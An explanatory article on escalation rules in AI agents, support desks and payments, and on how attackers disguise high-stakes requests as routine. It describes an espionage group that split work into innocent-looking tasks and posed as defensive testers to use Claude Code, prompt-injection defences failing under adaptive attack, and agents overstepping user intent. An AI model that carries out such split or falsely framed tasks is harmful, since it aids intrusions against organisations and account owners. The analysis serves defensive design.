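# High-stakes requests disguised as routine: defending AI escalation rules

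## How escalation rules work and what disguise does to them

An escalation rule decides whether an automated system handles a request itself or sends it for a stronger check, which may be a person, a more capable model or an extra procedure. Banks have long applied such rules to card payments, and companies now build them into customer-support assistants and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by acting in other systems. A request that isn't escalated takes the routine path, usually without any person seeing it. This gives attackers a reason to disguise a high-stakes request, which means making it look routine. The stakes are the loss that would follow if a harmful request went through.

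Systems escalate selectively because review is slow and costs money. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent that never escalates repeats its errors at scale. But an agent that always escalates saves nobody any work, and people who are asked about everything gradually stop looking closely at what they approve. This is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts.

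### One decision, step by step

A hypothetical company's support assistant receives 100,000 requests a day. One customer asks to change the phone number on an account. The assistant works out what action the request would require and assigns the request to a class, in this case changes to a login credential or recovery contact. It uses the class and whatever else it knows about the account to estimate how likely the request is to be harmful and how much harm it could do. It then compares the result with a threshold to decide where to route the request.

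Real systems often merge some of these steps. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with automatic checks, sorts the agent's tool calls (actions such as running a command or changing a file) largely by type. It immediately allows file reads and text searches, which cannot change anything, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can later inspect and undo. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. Its first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to lean towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons through whatever the filter flags. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks a human to step in. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode is now the standard setting on Pro, Max,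 Ultra and Team plans.

### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, L the loss if it goes through, d the share of harmful cases that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. Letting the request pass costs p × L on average. Sending it to review costs c for certain, plus the losses that the reviewer fails to catch, p × L × (1 − d). Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

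p × L × d > c

The left side is the average loss a review prevents. The formula leaves out the annoyance of honest customers who have to wait, but a company can put a price on that and add it to c.

The principle is older than language models. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, observed that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because wrongly approving it would cost far more than wrongly refusing it. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%.

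At the invented company, 2,000 of the 100,000 daily requests would change a login credential or recovery contact, and 20 of those are attempts to take over someone else's account. A takeover costs $2,000 and a review costs $4. If we assume for now that the reviewer is perfect, d is 1. Each credential change then carries an expected loss of $20, which is more than the $4 review, so the rule escalates it even though 99% of these customers are honest. Reviewing all 2,000 costs $8,000 a day and prevents $40,000 in losses. Reviewing all 100,000 requests would cost $400,000 and prevent the same losses.

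Now suppose the assistant misclassifies one of those credential changes as a general enquiry, a class for which the company estimates p at 1 in 100,000. The calculated expected loss is $0.02, so the request takes the routine path. If the assistant can still make the change, a successful takeover costs $2,000, as before.

| How the system sees the request | p | Expected loss | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
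| Credential change | 1 in 100 | $20 | Review |
| General enquiry | 1 in 100,000 | $0.02 | Routine path |
| Any other request, if all 20 attempts hide among them | about 1 in 4,900 | $0.41 | Routine path |

In the last row, all 20 attempts have moved out of the credential class. Even if the company knew this, they would be so thinly spread among the other 98,000 requests that reviewing all of those would cost about ten times what it saved. Meanwhile, the company would keep paying $7,920 a day to review 1,980 honest customers.

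### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

A check's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful requests it lets through. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless requests it stops or escalates. With no disguise, the invented company's rule has a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of about 2% (1,980 out of 99,980). If all 20 attackers disguise their requests successfully, the miss rate rises to 100% and the false-alarm rate doesn't change. An operator who watches only the volume of complaints and reviews would notice almost no difference.

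Reducing false alarms usually increases misses, and vice versa. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, Anthropic found that the fast filter alone would have stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. It missed 6.6% of a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. This trade-off is expected because the second stage reviews only the actions the filter flags, so it can clear them but can't catch what the filter missed. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

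The right balance depends on L, the size of the loss. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a rule that hands flagged questions to a model with weaker biological abilities. At Claude Fable 5's launch, the company deliberately let the rule catch almost every biology question because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. With a loss that large, even a tiny probability p clears the threshold. A later revision cut these handovers by about 85%, which gives some idea of how many ordinary users the caution had affected.

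### Who supplies the evidence

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju express the same rule as a confidence threshold. If a wrong action costs R times as much as a review, the system should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. For the invented company, R is 500, so the assistant should act alone only when it is at least 99.8% sure.

The experiment covered eight language models, all well behind today's best, and used recorded human decisions such as loan approvals. The accuracy at which a model became as likely to act as to escalate ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 90% for four of the others. After fine-tuning on worked examples of the calculation, the small model Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time when the prompt included a figure for how reliable its prediction was. Without that figure, its score fell to about 84% because it made up its own estimates, even though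 nobody in the experiment was trying to mislead it.

An AI system applying an escalation rule seldom gets such a figure from a neutral party. It has to estimate p and L from the request. The central weakness of escalation rules is that the requester supplies much of that request, including the wording, the stated reason, the claimed identity and any attached documents. In the example, the fall from $20 to $0.02 required only a different reading of one message, and the message's writer had the strongest reason to bring that reading about.

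Anthropic's engineers found a related problem in one product. Their classifier did worse on the overreach cases when it could read the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, so they removed both and kept only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. They think the agent's framing had influenced the classifier's decisions, but they also think a shorter transcript is easier to read, so the drop in performance does not measure persuasion alone.

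### Traffic that an adversary chooses

Teams normally test an escalation rule on past traffic, but a good score there is weak evidence that the rule will work against an attacker, partly because so few requests need escalating. At the invented company, a rule that never escalated anything would handle 99.98% of requests correctly. The sensible rule, which reviews every credential change, handles only 98.02% correctly because it stops 1,980 honest customers.

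The deeper problem is that attackers adapt to the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) traces this problem to an assumption behind nearly all data-mining methods, that the data would look the same whatever the classifier did. Spam and fraud violate that assumption. The paper models the situation as a game in which each change to a message reduces the adversary's payoff. The adversary makes the changes that get the message past the filter with the smallest loss, as long as the gain exceeds that loss. The model also limits how far disguise can go, because a spammer will not rewrite an email so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything.

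*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models ordinary use as random and independent of the players' choices, while the attacker chooses the harmful traffic. If this model is roughly right, a rule's false-alarm rate in testing should carry over to real use fairly well, but its miss rate should not. Suppose a rule missed 5% of last year's takeover attempts. That figure is an average over last year's attackers. If the missed attempts shared a feature, an attacker who discovers it may get through nearly every time.

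Tuning a rule for accuracy on ordinary requests can make it perform worse on disguised ones. *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (2019) compares two classifiers in simulation. The one that did better on unaltered data did worse in both scenarios where an adversary altered the data. This shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how common it is.

More recent evidence comes from defences against prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that held up well against a fixed set of attacks failed up to 50% of the time once the attacks adapted to them. The adaptive tests used 40 cases from a subset labelled vulnerable, so 50% is too pessimistic an estimate for typical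 traffic, but the gap between the fixed and adaptive results is still hard to dismiss.

Learning to defer, the academic field closest to escalation rules, developed largely without considering adversaries. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) treats the decision to predict or hand over to a human as a problem in cost-sensitive learning, the subject of Elkan's paper. Five years later, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues found in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) that designers of such systems still typically assumed clean inputs.

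### Three forms of disguise

Disguise takes three general forms, and each one works on particular terms of the expected-cost rule.

- **Describing an action as something milder** moves the request into a class with a lower p, a lower L or both. The credential change that reads as a general enquiry is an example.
- **Dividing an action into small parts** leaves each part with a small loss of its own. A rule that compares requests with the threshold one at a time never adds the parts up.
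- **Borrowing the appearance of a trusted source**, such as a known customer or a colleague, lowers p while the action itself stays in plain view.

These disguises combine easily. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to target roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators split the work into small tasks that looked innocent without their context. They also presented it as defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, which disguised both the nature of the work and its source.

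A harmful request described in milder terms is hardest to detect where harmful and harmless work overlap. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic says sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity to make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. In such cases, a classifier may describe the task correctly but be unable to determine who is asking or why.

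### Honest mistakes and missing checks

Harmful requests also reach the routine path without any disguise. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built fifty scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee holds a delegation and forbidden after someone revokes it. They tested eight guardrails, which are automatic checks that run before an agent acts, on 80 permitted and 80 forbidden cases. Two guardrails judged all 160 correctly. Three others always returned a usable answer but let through between 6 and 17 of the forbidden operations and refused between 8 and 15 of the permitted ones. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in Claude Code were also mistakes about permission. The classifier recognised the dangerous action but misjudged whether something the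 user had said amounted to consent.

Accidental misclassification should be treated separately from disguise because its rate is fairly stable, so a test on a representative sample of traffic gives a usable estimate of next month's rate. The same blind spot does far more harm once an attacker finds it and starts sending requests that exploit it.

A missing check is a different kind of fault. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) acknowledges that in the Instagram takeovers of 2026, the recovery system did not properly verify that the email address a requester gave belonged to the account. The company has to add that check, because more accurate estimates of p or L would not fix the fault.

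## Account takeovers through support desks and support assistants

Support desks help people get back into accounts they have lost. Someone trying to take over another person's account can ask for the same help, and the request will look much like an honest one. In the Instagram takeovers of 2026, an AI-assisted desk gave that help to attackers for just over six weeks.

### The Instagram case

The tool, High Touch Support, served people locked out of their Instagram accounts. A user could ask it to email a password-reset link. Meta explained in a June 5, 2026 letter to Nebraska's attorney general that, because of the faulty address check, the link could go to an address with no connection to the account. Whoever received it could choose a new password and, if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, log in.

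According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on April 17, Meta discovered it on May 31, and it affected 20,225 people, including 30 in Maine. That averages about 460 accounts a day, although the real pace may have been very uneven. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reports that word of the flaw began to spread on Telegram the same day Meta discovered it. Over the same weekend, hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. Meta does not explain in its letter how it found the flaw, but the timing suggests that the publicity may have helped. A random check of completed resets might have turned up the mismatched addresses sooner.

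The losses varied greatly between accounts. The hackers said on Telegram that they had seized short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. An intruder in an ordinary account could read private messages, see the owner's date of birth and contact details, and reach linked services. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

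Meta describes its count as an upper bound. The count covers accounts that had their password reset through the tool, lacked two-factor authentication, and showed signs that an unauthorised person had probably got in. Some of those logins may have come from the real owners using the tool as intended. Meta gives this explanation for the 37 users in Nebraska, and SecurityWeek applies it to the full 20,225. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, in the newsletter *this week in security*, instead gives the figure as a minimum, "at least" 20,225 people.

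The figure is an upper limit only on the number of accounts that intruders entered. It leaves out accounts where an attacker reset the password but then could not log in. The address check failed for those accounts too, so the total number of failures could be considerably larger.

Two-factor authentication stopped the login because the reset link replaced only the password. Logging in to a protected account also required a second proof, such as a code from the owner's phone, which the link did not let the attacker control. This check ran at login, so it did not depend on any earlier decision by the support tool. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers said their method failed on accounts with this protection. Even a code sent by text message, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

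One press account appears to contradict this. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, writes that changing the email address allowed hackers to complete two-factor authentication. The most likely explanation is a confusion between a two-factor code and a one-time code sent by email. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers' video showed the assistant sending a one-time code to the new address before the reset. Such a code looks like a second factor, but it proves only that the requester controls the address they just supplied.

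On the day it discovered the flaw, Meta disabled the AI-assisted tool and cancelled every reset link issued through it. It then required a security checkpoint before anyone could use a potentially affected account, and told the owners of those accounts to set new passwords through verified channels. Meta promised to repair the address check before bringing the tool back, and began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

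### Did hackers persuade the assistant?

Many press accounts say hackers talked an assistant into handing over accounts, and this week in security says they tricked it repeatedly. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help and as vulnerable to persuasion as human support staff. Meta says the tool itself worked as intended and blames a bug in a "separate code path", a different part of the software that handled the request.

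Both sides agree that someone asked for access through a new email address and the system complied, but they disagree about which component should have refused.

The ease of the attack gives some support to Meta's diagnosis. SecurityWeek says that hackers took over many accounts "simply by asking", which suggests they may not have had to persuade the assistant. But an assistant with no instruction to distrust new addresses would also comply with a plain request, so this evidence is inconclusive. Meta also has an interest in clearing its AI product of blame. Its planned repair is consistent with its diagnosis, since it intends to fix the address check and doesn't mention retraining the assistant. Switching the assistant off is weaker evidence, because that was a quick way to stop the attacks whichever component was at fault.

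If the press accounts are right, Meta might respond by training the assistant further to detect suspicious requests, or by having a second model flag doubtful conversations. This would lower the miss rate, but probably not to zero, and attackers could keep trying until something worked. Meta would also have to worry about every other action the assistant was authorized to take, because an assistant that can be manipulated over a password may be open to manipulation in other areas.

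If Meta is right, a more suspicious assistant would have been a poor substitute for the missing check. It might have turned away some of the hackers, but it would have been guessing at something that software can establish exactly by comparing two addresses. It would also have turned away some honest users who sounded suspicious. Any other form or page that led into the faulty code would still have been vulnerable, even one with no AI in it.

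The first repair should be to have ordinary software compare the addresses, with no way for the assistant to skip the check. That would have stopped this attack whichever explanation is correct, whereas retraining the assistant would leave the bug in place if Meta's diagnosis is right.

However, a strict comparison would refuse some legitimate users who are locked out of Instagram and have also lost the email account they registered with. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security lists relinking a lost email address among the tasks that Meta gave the assistant. If that is correct, Meta cannot forbid new addresses in every case and has to offer these users another way to prove who they are.

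The attack therefore worked mainly because a check was missing, though it involved some disguise. The hackers posed as account owners and, according to Krebs on Security, made their connections appear to come from near the owners' homes, so the requests seemed to come from a trusted source. But they openly asked for access to an account, without describing the action as something milder or dividing it into parts, so classifying the request better would not have stopped them.

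But persuasion is a real risk in other products. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* describes research that Inti De Ceukelaire presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026. The research showed that outsiders could get such agents to reveal secrets and take unauthorised actions.

### Clorox and Cognizant

Companies had this problem with human support staff long before they introduced AI. In July 2025, the bleach maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT contractor that ran its service desk, over a very costly cyberattack in August 2023. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* reports Clorox's allegation that a hacker repeatedly phoned the desk to ask for employees' passwords, and that the staff supplied them without verifying the caller's identity. According to Clorox, three partial transcripts included in the lawsuit show that the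 staff did not even ask for an employee number or the name of the caller's manager.

Clorox also says that it had given Cognizant straightforward procedures for authenticating callers, according to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*. If that is true, the staff would have skipped a check that the reset process did not force them to perform. The result would be much the same as at Instagram, where the cause was software that failed to make a comparison.

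Clorox is claiming $380 million in damages, plus punitive damages. About $50 million of the $380 million is for repairing the damage, and the rest is for the period when Clorox could not ship products to retailers. Clorox also accuses Cognizant of hampering the recovery by failing to deactivate certain accounts or restore data properly. So even by Clorox's own account, the $380 million reflects how far the intruders could get and how long the recovery took, as well as the bad password resets.

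Cognizant rejects the accusation. *Cognizant calls Clorox’s cyber team ‘inept’, accuses it of shifting blame* (Croft, 2025) quotes the company as saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow scope of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed". Cognizant says that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity and that Clorox's own defences were too poor to contain the attack. In these statements, Cognizant disputes who was responsible for security but does not address whether its staff verified the callers.

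This reply is partly reasonable. A single reset password shouldn't be enough to shut down a company, and better internal defences might have reduced the loss. The point about scope is less convincing, because anyone who can reset a password decides, in practice, who gets into the account. That is a security decision even if the contract calls it help-desk work.

In March 2026, a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but allowed most of the lawsuit to continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The courts have not yet decided whether Cognizant's staff did what Clorox alleges.

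Maxie Reynolds, a social-engineering expert who was not involved in the case, told Reuters that judging it fairly would require the full transcripts. But if the caller only had to ask, Reynolds said, the failure was negligence, not social engineering, the term for manipulating people into giving up access. The Instagram dispute depends on the same distinction. Training staff to recognise manipulation helps when callers are deceiving them, but it does little if staff don't ask callers to prove anything.

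### SIM swaps at five US carriers

Neither case shows how often such requests succeed, because the public hears mainly about the successful ones. A 2019 experiment on SIM swaps gives better evidence. In a SIM swap, a phone company moves a customer's number to a new SIM card. Customers need this when a card fails or they change phones. An impostor who gets a swap approved starts receiving the victim's calls and text messages, including login codes.

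In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) tested how well five US carriers checked these requests. The Princeton researchers opened ten prepaid accounts with each carrier and used every account for at least a week to build a normal history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service and asked for a swap, all giving the same ordinary reason. They played an attacker who knew little more than the victim's name and phone number. When they could not answer a security question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten. The team owned all 50 accounts, so no real customer lost service.

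The carriers granted 39 of the 50 requests.

| Carrier | Swapped after the caller passed a check | Swapped with no successful check | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Verizon | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracfone | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| US Mobile | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Representatives at the three large carriers checked the callers but still approved all 30 requests. The carriers accepted recent calls or payments as proof of identity, even though an outsider could influence those records. A caller who failed several checks could still get through by passing one, so an impostor needed to answer only the easiest question.

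Tracfone and US Mobile had the opposite problem. The callers could not answer any of the carriers' questions correctly, so the checks would have kept them out, but in nine calls the representatives did not insist on the checks. Lee and colleagues concluded that the carriers' internal systems allowed a representative to change the SIM without first authenticating the customer. Clorox alleges much the same failure at its own service desk. Better training might have made such failures less common, but the researchers stressed that carriers also needed technical safeguards.

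Ten calls per carrier is a small sample, but 30 successes in 30 calls would be unlikely if the true success rate at the large carriers had been much below 90%. The researchers considered their results a lower bound on what real attackers could achieve, since their callers relied only on a script and persistence. The results apply most directly to prepaid accounts, which made up about 21% of US wireless connections at the time. A follow-up with one contract account at each of the three large carriers weakly suggested that contract accounts had stronger checks, but three accounts are too few to establish this.

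The study describes past practices, some of which began to change soon after it. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to authenticate customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, started work on new rules in September 2021, and its acting chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, cited the study as a reason. Lee and colleagues say the commission cited the study more than 50 times when it adopted the rules in November 2023.

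The rules, which the FCC (2023) published that December, require carriers to authenticate a customer securely before moving a number to a new device or provider. Carriers must also notify the customer immediately when someone requests such a change, so the real owner can object even if an impostor has convinced the representative. According to the National Law Review, carriers must also prevent support staff from seeing certain customer data until the caller has passed authentication. The Princeton researchers had recommended this because some representatives gave callers hints from the account record.

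In July 2024, at the request of three industry groups, the FCC suspended the compliance deadline for all the rules. Carriers would not have to comply until the Office of Management and Budget had reviewed the paperwork requirements and the FCC had announced a new date, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024).

T-Mobile says successful SIM-swap attacks on its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*. The company credits measures including identity checks and features that protect a number from being moved. The figure is self-reported and starts a year before the FCC adopted its rules, so it can't show how much the rules contributed. But it suggests that a carrier can greatly reduce these takeovers while still replacing SIM cards for honest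 customers.

### A small change that transfers the whole account

Support desks routinely make small changes to customers' records, such as a new email address, password or SIM card, nearly always for honest people. But these details determine who can get into an account, so changing them for an impostor gives that person access to everything in it.

A company can therefore easily underestimate the stakes even when it has classified the request correctly. At the invented company, where 1 in 100 credential changes is a takeover attempt, a $4 review by a perfect reviewer pays for itself only if the company estimates the loss from a takeover at more than $400. The true loss is $2,000. But if the company sees the request as a minor record correction and estimates that a mistake would cost $50 to fix, it calculates an expected loss of only $0.50. The rule then sends every credential change down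 the routine path, even when an attacker has disguised nothing.

The loss can also spread beyond the company that makes the change. Lee and colleagues examined 145 websites that used text messages or phone calls for authentication. On 17 of them, an attacker who had taken over a phone number could get into an account without the password, because the site would use the number both to reset the password and to confirm the login. The phone company that approved the SIM swap had no record of those accounts and no way to estimate their value. In the Instagram case, a text-message code would probably have protected a user from the faulty reset tool, but only as long as the phone company did not transfer the user's number to an attacker.

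Identity is also particularly hard to prove during account recovery, because most people who contact a desk about a lost account no longer have the password, phone or email address that would normally identify them. An impostor lacks the same things and can give the same explanation. Ten of the websites in the Princeton study recommended secure login methods but also suggested weaker backups, such as text messages or personal questions. An attacker could ignore the secure method and use the backup.

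A company that closes off these weaker routes will refuse or delay some genuine owners. According to the blog quoted by Krebs on Security, before Meta introduced the assistant, recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Such delays give a company good reason to speed up recovery, but faster recovery helps impostors as much as honest customers.

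## Payments that avoid checks by looking small or familiar

Banks and other payment providers face the same trade-off between speed and security as support desks. In the European Union, the law specifies which payments a provider may treat as routine, and authorities publish figures on the resulting fraud.

### Strong customer authentication and its exemptions

Anyone making an electronic payment in the EU must normally prove their identity with at least two independent factors, such as a password and a code from their own phone. This is called strong customer authentication (SCA). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) lets payment providers skip it for several kinds of payment, including those below. Remote payments are made online or through another distance channel.

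| Exemption | Which payments qualify | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Low value, remote | Up to €30 | A cap on the running total (€100) or on the number of payments (five) since the last SCA |
| Low value, contactless | Up to €50 | The same, with a €150 total |
| Trusted beneficiary | Payee is on the customer's own list | SCA whenever the customer creates or changes the list |
| Recurring payment | Same amount to the same payee | SCA for the first payment and any change |
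| Transaction risk analysis | Remote payments that the provider rates low-risk, up to €500 at most | Provider loses the exemption if its fraud rate stays too high |

The running caps stop a thief from taking a large sum through many small payments. For trusted and recurring payees, the provider checks the customer's identity when the customer first approves the payee, and later payments can go through without a check. A stranger can't avoid the check by resembling a regular payee, because the provider relies on its own record of what the customer approved.

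Transaction risk analysis is the closest of these exemptions to the expected-cost rule. The amount limit caps the loss L, and the provider estimates the probability of fraud p from evidence such as the customer's past spending and the location of both parties. The provider can't use the exemption if it detects malware, an unusual device or a known fraud pattern. Most of this evidence comes from the provider's own systems, so the payer can't just assert it, but attackers can fake a location, as the Instagram hackers did.

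This exemption also depends on the provider's fraud rate, which it calculates over rolling 90-day periods. If the rate exceeds a reference level for two quarters in a row, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments in that range. It can start again once its rate has been at or below the reference level for one quarter.

### Fraud with and without SCA

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect figures on payment fraud. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* covers 2022 to 2024 in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Total payments also grew, so the fraud rate stayed at about 0.002%, or €2 in every €100,000.

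| 2024 | SCA share by value | SCA share by number | Fraud | Fraud rate by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers (account to account) | 77% | about 71% | €2.5 billion | 0.001% |
| Card payments | 64% | 40% | €1.3 billion | 0.033% |
| E-money (electronic prepaid balances) | 70% | 38% | €0.1 billion | 0.018% |

Cards have a much lower SCA share by number than by value, mainly because so many card payments are small contactless purchases.

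For card payments within the EEA, the fraud rate without SCA was twice the rate with it. For credit transfers, however, authenticated transfers had a higher fraud rate than exempt ones. Providers tend to authenticate the larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt ones, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts, are unattractive to criminals, so the higher rate doesn't show that SCA makes transfers less safe.

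A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a bank handles €100 million in transfers to new payees and another €100 million between customers' own accounts. Without SCA, fraudsters would steal €10,000 from the first group and €500 from the second. The bank applies SCA only to the first group, where it stops 80% of the fraud, so losses there fall to €2,000 while losses in the exempt group stay at €500. The authenticated transfers still have four times the fraud rate of the exempt ones, even though SCA prevented €8,000 in losses. If the bank switched SCA off because of that higher rate, losses on transfers to new payees would rise back to €10,000.

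The card comparison is better evidence that SCA works. Providers use transaction risk analysis to exempt payments they consider safe, which should reduce fraud among payments without SCA, yet those payments still had twice the fraud. But they also include payments outside the scope of SCA, such as those a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, which may be riskier for other reasons. The gap therefore suggests that SCA reduces fraud but doesn't show by how much.

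Card fraud was about 17 times higher when the other provider was outside the EEA, where SCA may not be mandatory, than for domestic payments. This figure is less useful for judging SCA's effect. Even authenticated card payments had a much higher fraud rate when they went outside the EEA, so missing SCA can't explain the whole difference. The EBA and ECB suggest that poor cooperation between providers in different countries may contribute.

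When announcing the report, the EBA (2025) said that SCA, required since 2020, had helped reduce fraud. This is plausible, but complete data start only in 2022, so we can't confirm it by comparing fraud before and after the requirement. Applying SCA to a random share of otherwise exempt payments would be a better test.

### Do fraudsters aim for the exemptions?

The EBA and ECB also break down fraud by the reason for skipping SCA. These are the rates by value for the second half of 2024, with full-year averages in the last row.

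| Reason for skipping SCA | Remote card payments | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | 0.11% | under 0.0005% |
| Trusted beneficiary | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% | under 0.0005% |
| Transaction risk analysis | 0.08% | 0.003% |
| All payments, with or without SCA | 0.091% | 0.001% |

The authorities note that most exempt categories of remote card payment have higher fraud rates than the 0.033% average for all cards, and suggest that fraudsters may be targeting the exemptions. However, that average includes purchases in shops, where fraud is rare. Compared with the 0.091% average for remote card payments, the rates for low-value and recurring payments are only slightly higher, and the rates for the other two categories are lower. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, above both low-value limits, though many could have been smaller. The report does not break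 fraud down by amount, so it can't show whether fraudulent payments cluster just below a limit.

A small amount alone does not seem to make a payment safe. Low-value contactless payments in shops had a fraud rate that rounds to 0.00%, compared with 0.11% for low-value remote payments. This is probably because a thief in a shop needs the card or a linked device, while a thief online may need only the card details.

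The evidence on familiar payees is mixed. Payments exempted because they went to trusted beneficiaries had the highest fraud rate of any exemption for credit transfers, but one of the lowest for remote card payments. The card rate had fallen from 0.19% in late 2022, so a single half-year is a poor guide.

The highest rate for remote cards, 0.16%, was in the "other" category, which providers use mainly for payments they consider outside the scope of SCA. About a quarter of remote card payments without SCA were in this category in 2024. The EBA and ECB doubt that all of them belonged there and want further investigation. Providers may therefore be skipping SCA on some payments because they have misclassified them.

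### When the real customer is deceived

Strong customer authentication (SCA) checks who is paying, so it offers little protection when a fraudster persuades the real customer to pay, for instance by impersonating their bank. The EBA and ECB call this manipulation of the payer. EU rules also tie the authentication code for a remote payment to one amount and one payee, so a thief can't reuse it for a different payment. But a customer who believes the fraudster's story will approve that amount and payee.

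Manipulation of the payer accounted for roughly €1.9 billion of credit transfer fraud in 2024, or 74% of the total by value, up from 65% a year earlier. Fraudsters may have turned to persuasion partly because strong customer authentication (SCA) made it harder to issue payments themselves. But social media has also made it easier to find and groom victims, and the data don't show how much each cause contributed.

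Since October 2025, most providers in the euro area have also had to offer Verification of Payee, which compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. The fraud figures end before then, so they don't show how much it helps.

A provider that skips SCA under an exemption is liable for any unauthorised payment. But when a deceived customer authenticates a payment, the provider may treat it as authorised and refuse a refund. Customers bore about 85% of credit transfer losses in 2024, compared with 38% of card losses. A bank that applied the expected-cost rule only to its own losses would set L far too low for these payments and review too few of them.

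### New bank details for a supplier

Businesses face a similar fraud, business email compromise, in which criminals pose by email as a supplier, colleague or lawyer to redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), based on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from this fraud at $3.05 billion in 2025, up from $2.77 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud cost victims more. The average loss across the 24,768 complaints was about $123,000. Businesses attributed just over $30 million of the losses to scams involving AI, though victims often can't tell whether a scammer used it.

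One common fraudulent request is to update a supplier's bank details. It looks clerical because no money moves at the time. The company later pays a genuine invoice from a long-standing supplier, for the expected amount. Only the account number is new, so a check at that stage may find nothing unusual.

The stakes of changing a supplier's payment details are therefore the total that could be misdirected before anyone notices. Suppose the invented company pays a supplier $40,000 a month and would take two months to notice that the money was going to the wrong account. A fraudulent change would cost $80,000, so a $4 review by a perfect reviewer would pay for itself if more than 1 in 20,000 such requests were fraudulent.

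Banks sometimes catch a fraudulent payment that the payer missed. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had already frozen the account because of a $1.3 million fraud against a home buyer in Missouri, so it asked the city's bank to confirm the payment instructions. The instructions were false, and the city's bank recalled the money. The warning came from the account's history, which the scammer could not alter.

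### Splitting cash to avoid a report

US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government. According to Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a common way to avoid a report is to break a large deposit into several smaller ones, which is a form of structuring. The customer may make each deposit openly and under their own name, since a single small deposit doesn't trigger a report.

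Lowering the threshold would produce more reports about ordinary customers and give evaders a new figure to stay under. US law instead makes it an offence to split payments to avoid a report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone trying to evade the reporting rules from causing a bank to miss a required report.

Structuring transactions to evade a reporting requirement carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The maximum rises to ten years if the offender is also breaking another US law, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Prosecutors don't have to show that the cash came from crime, because a second crime only raises the maximum.

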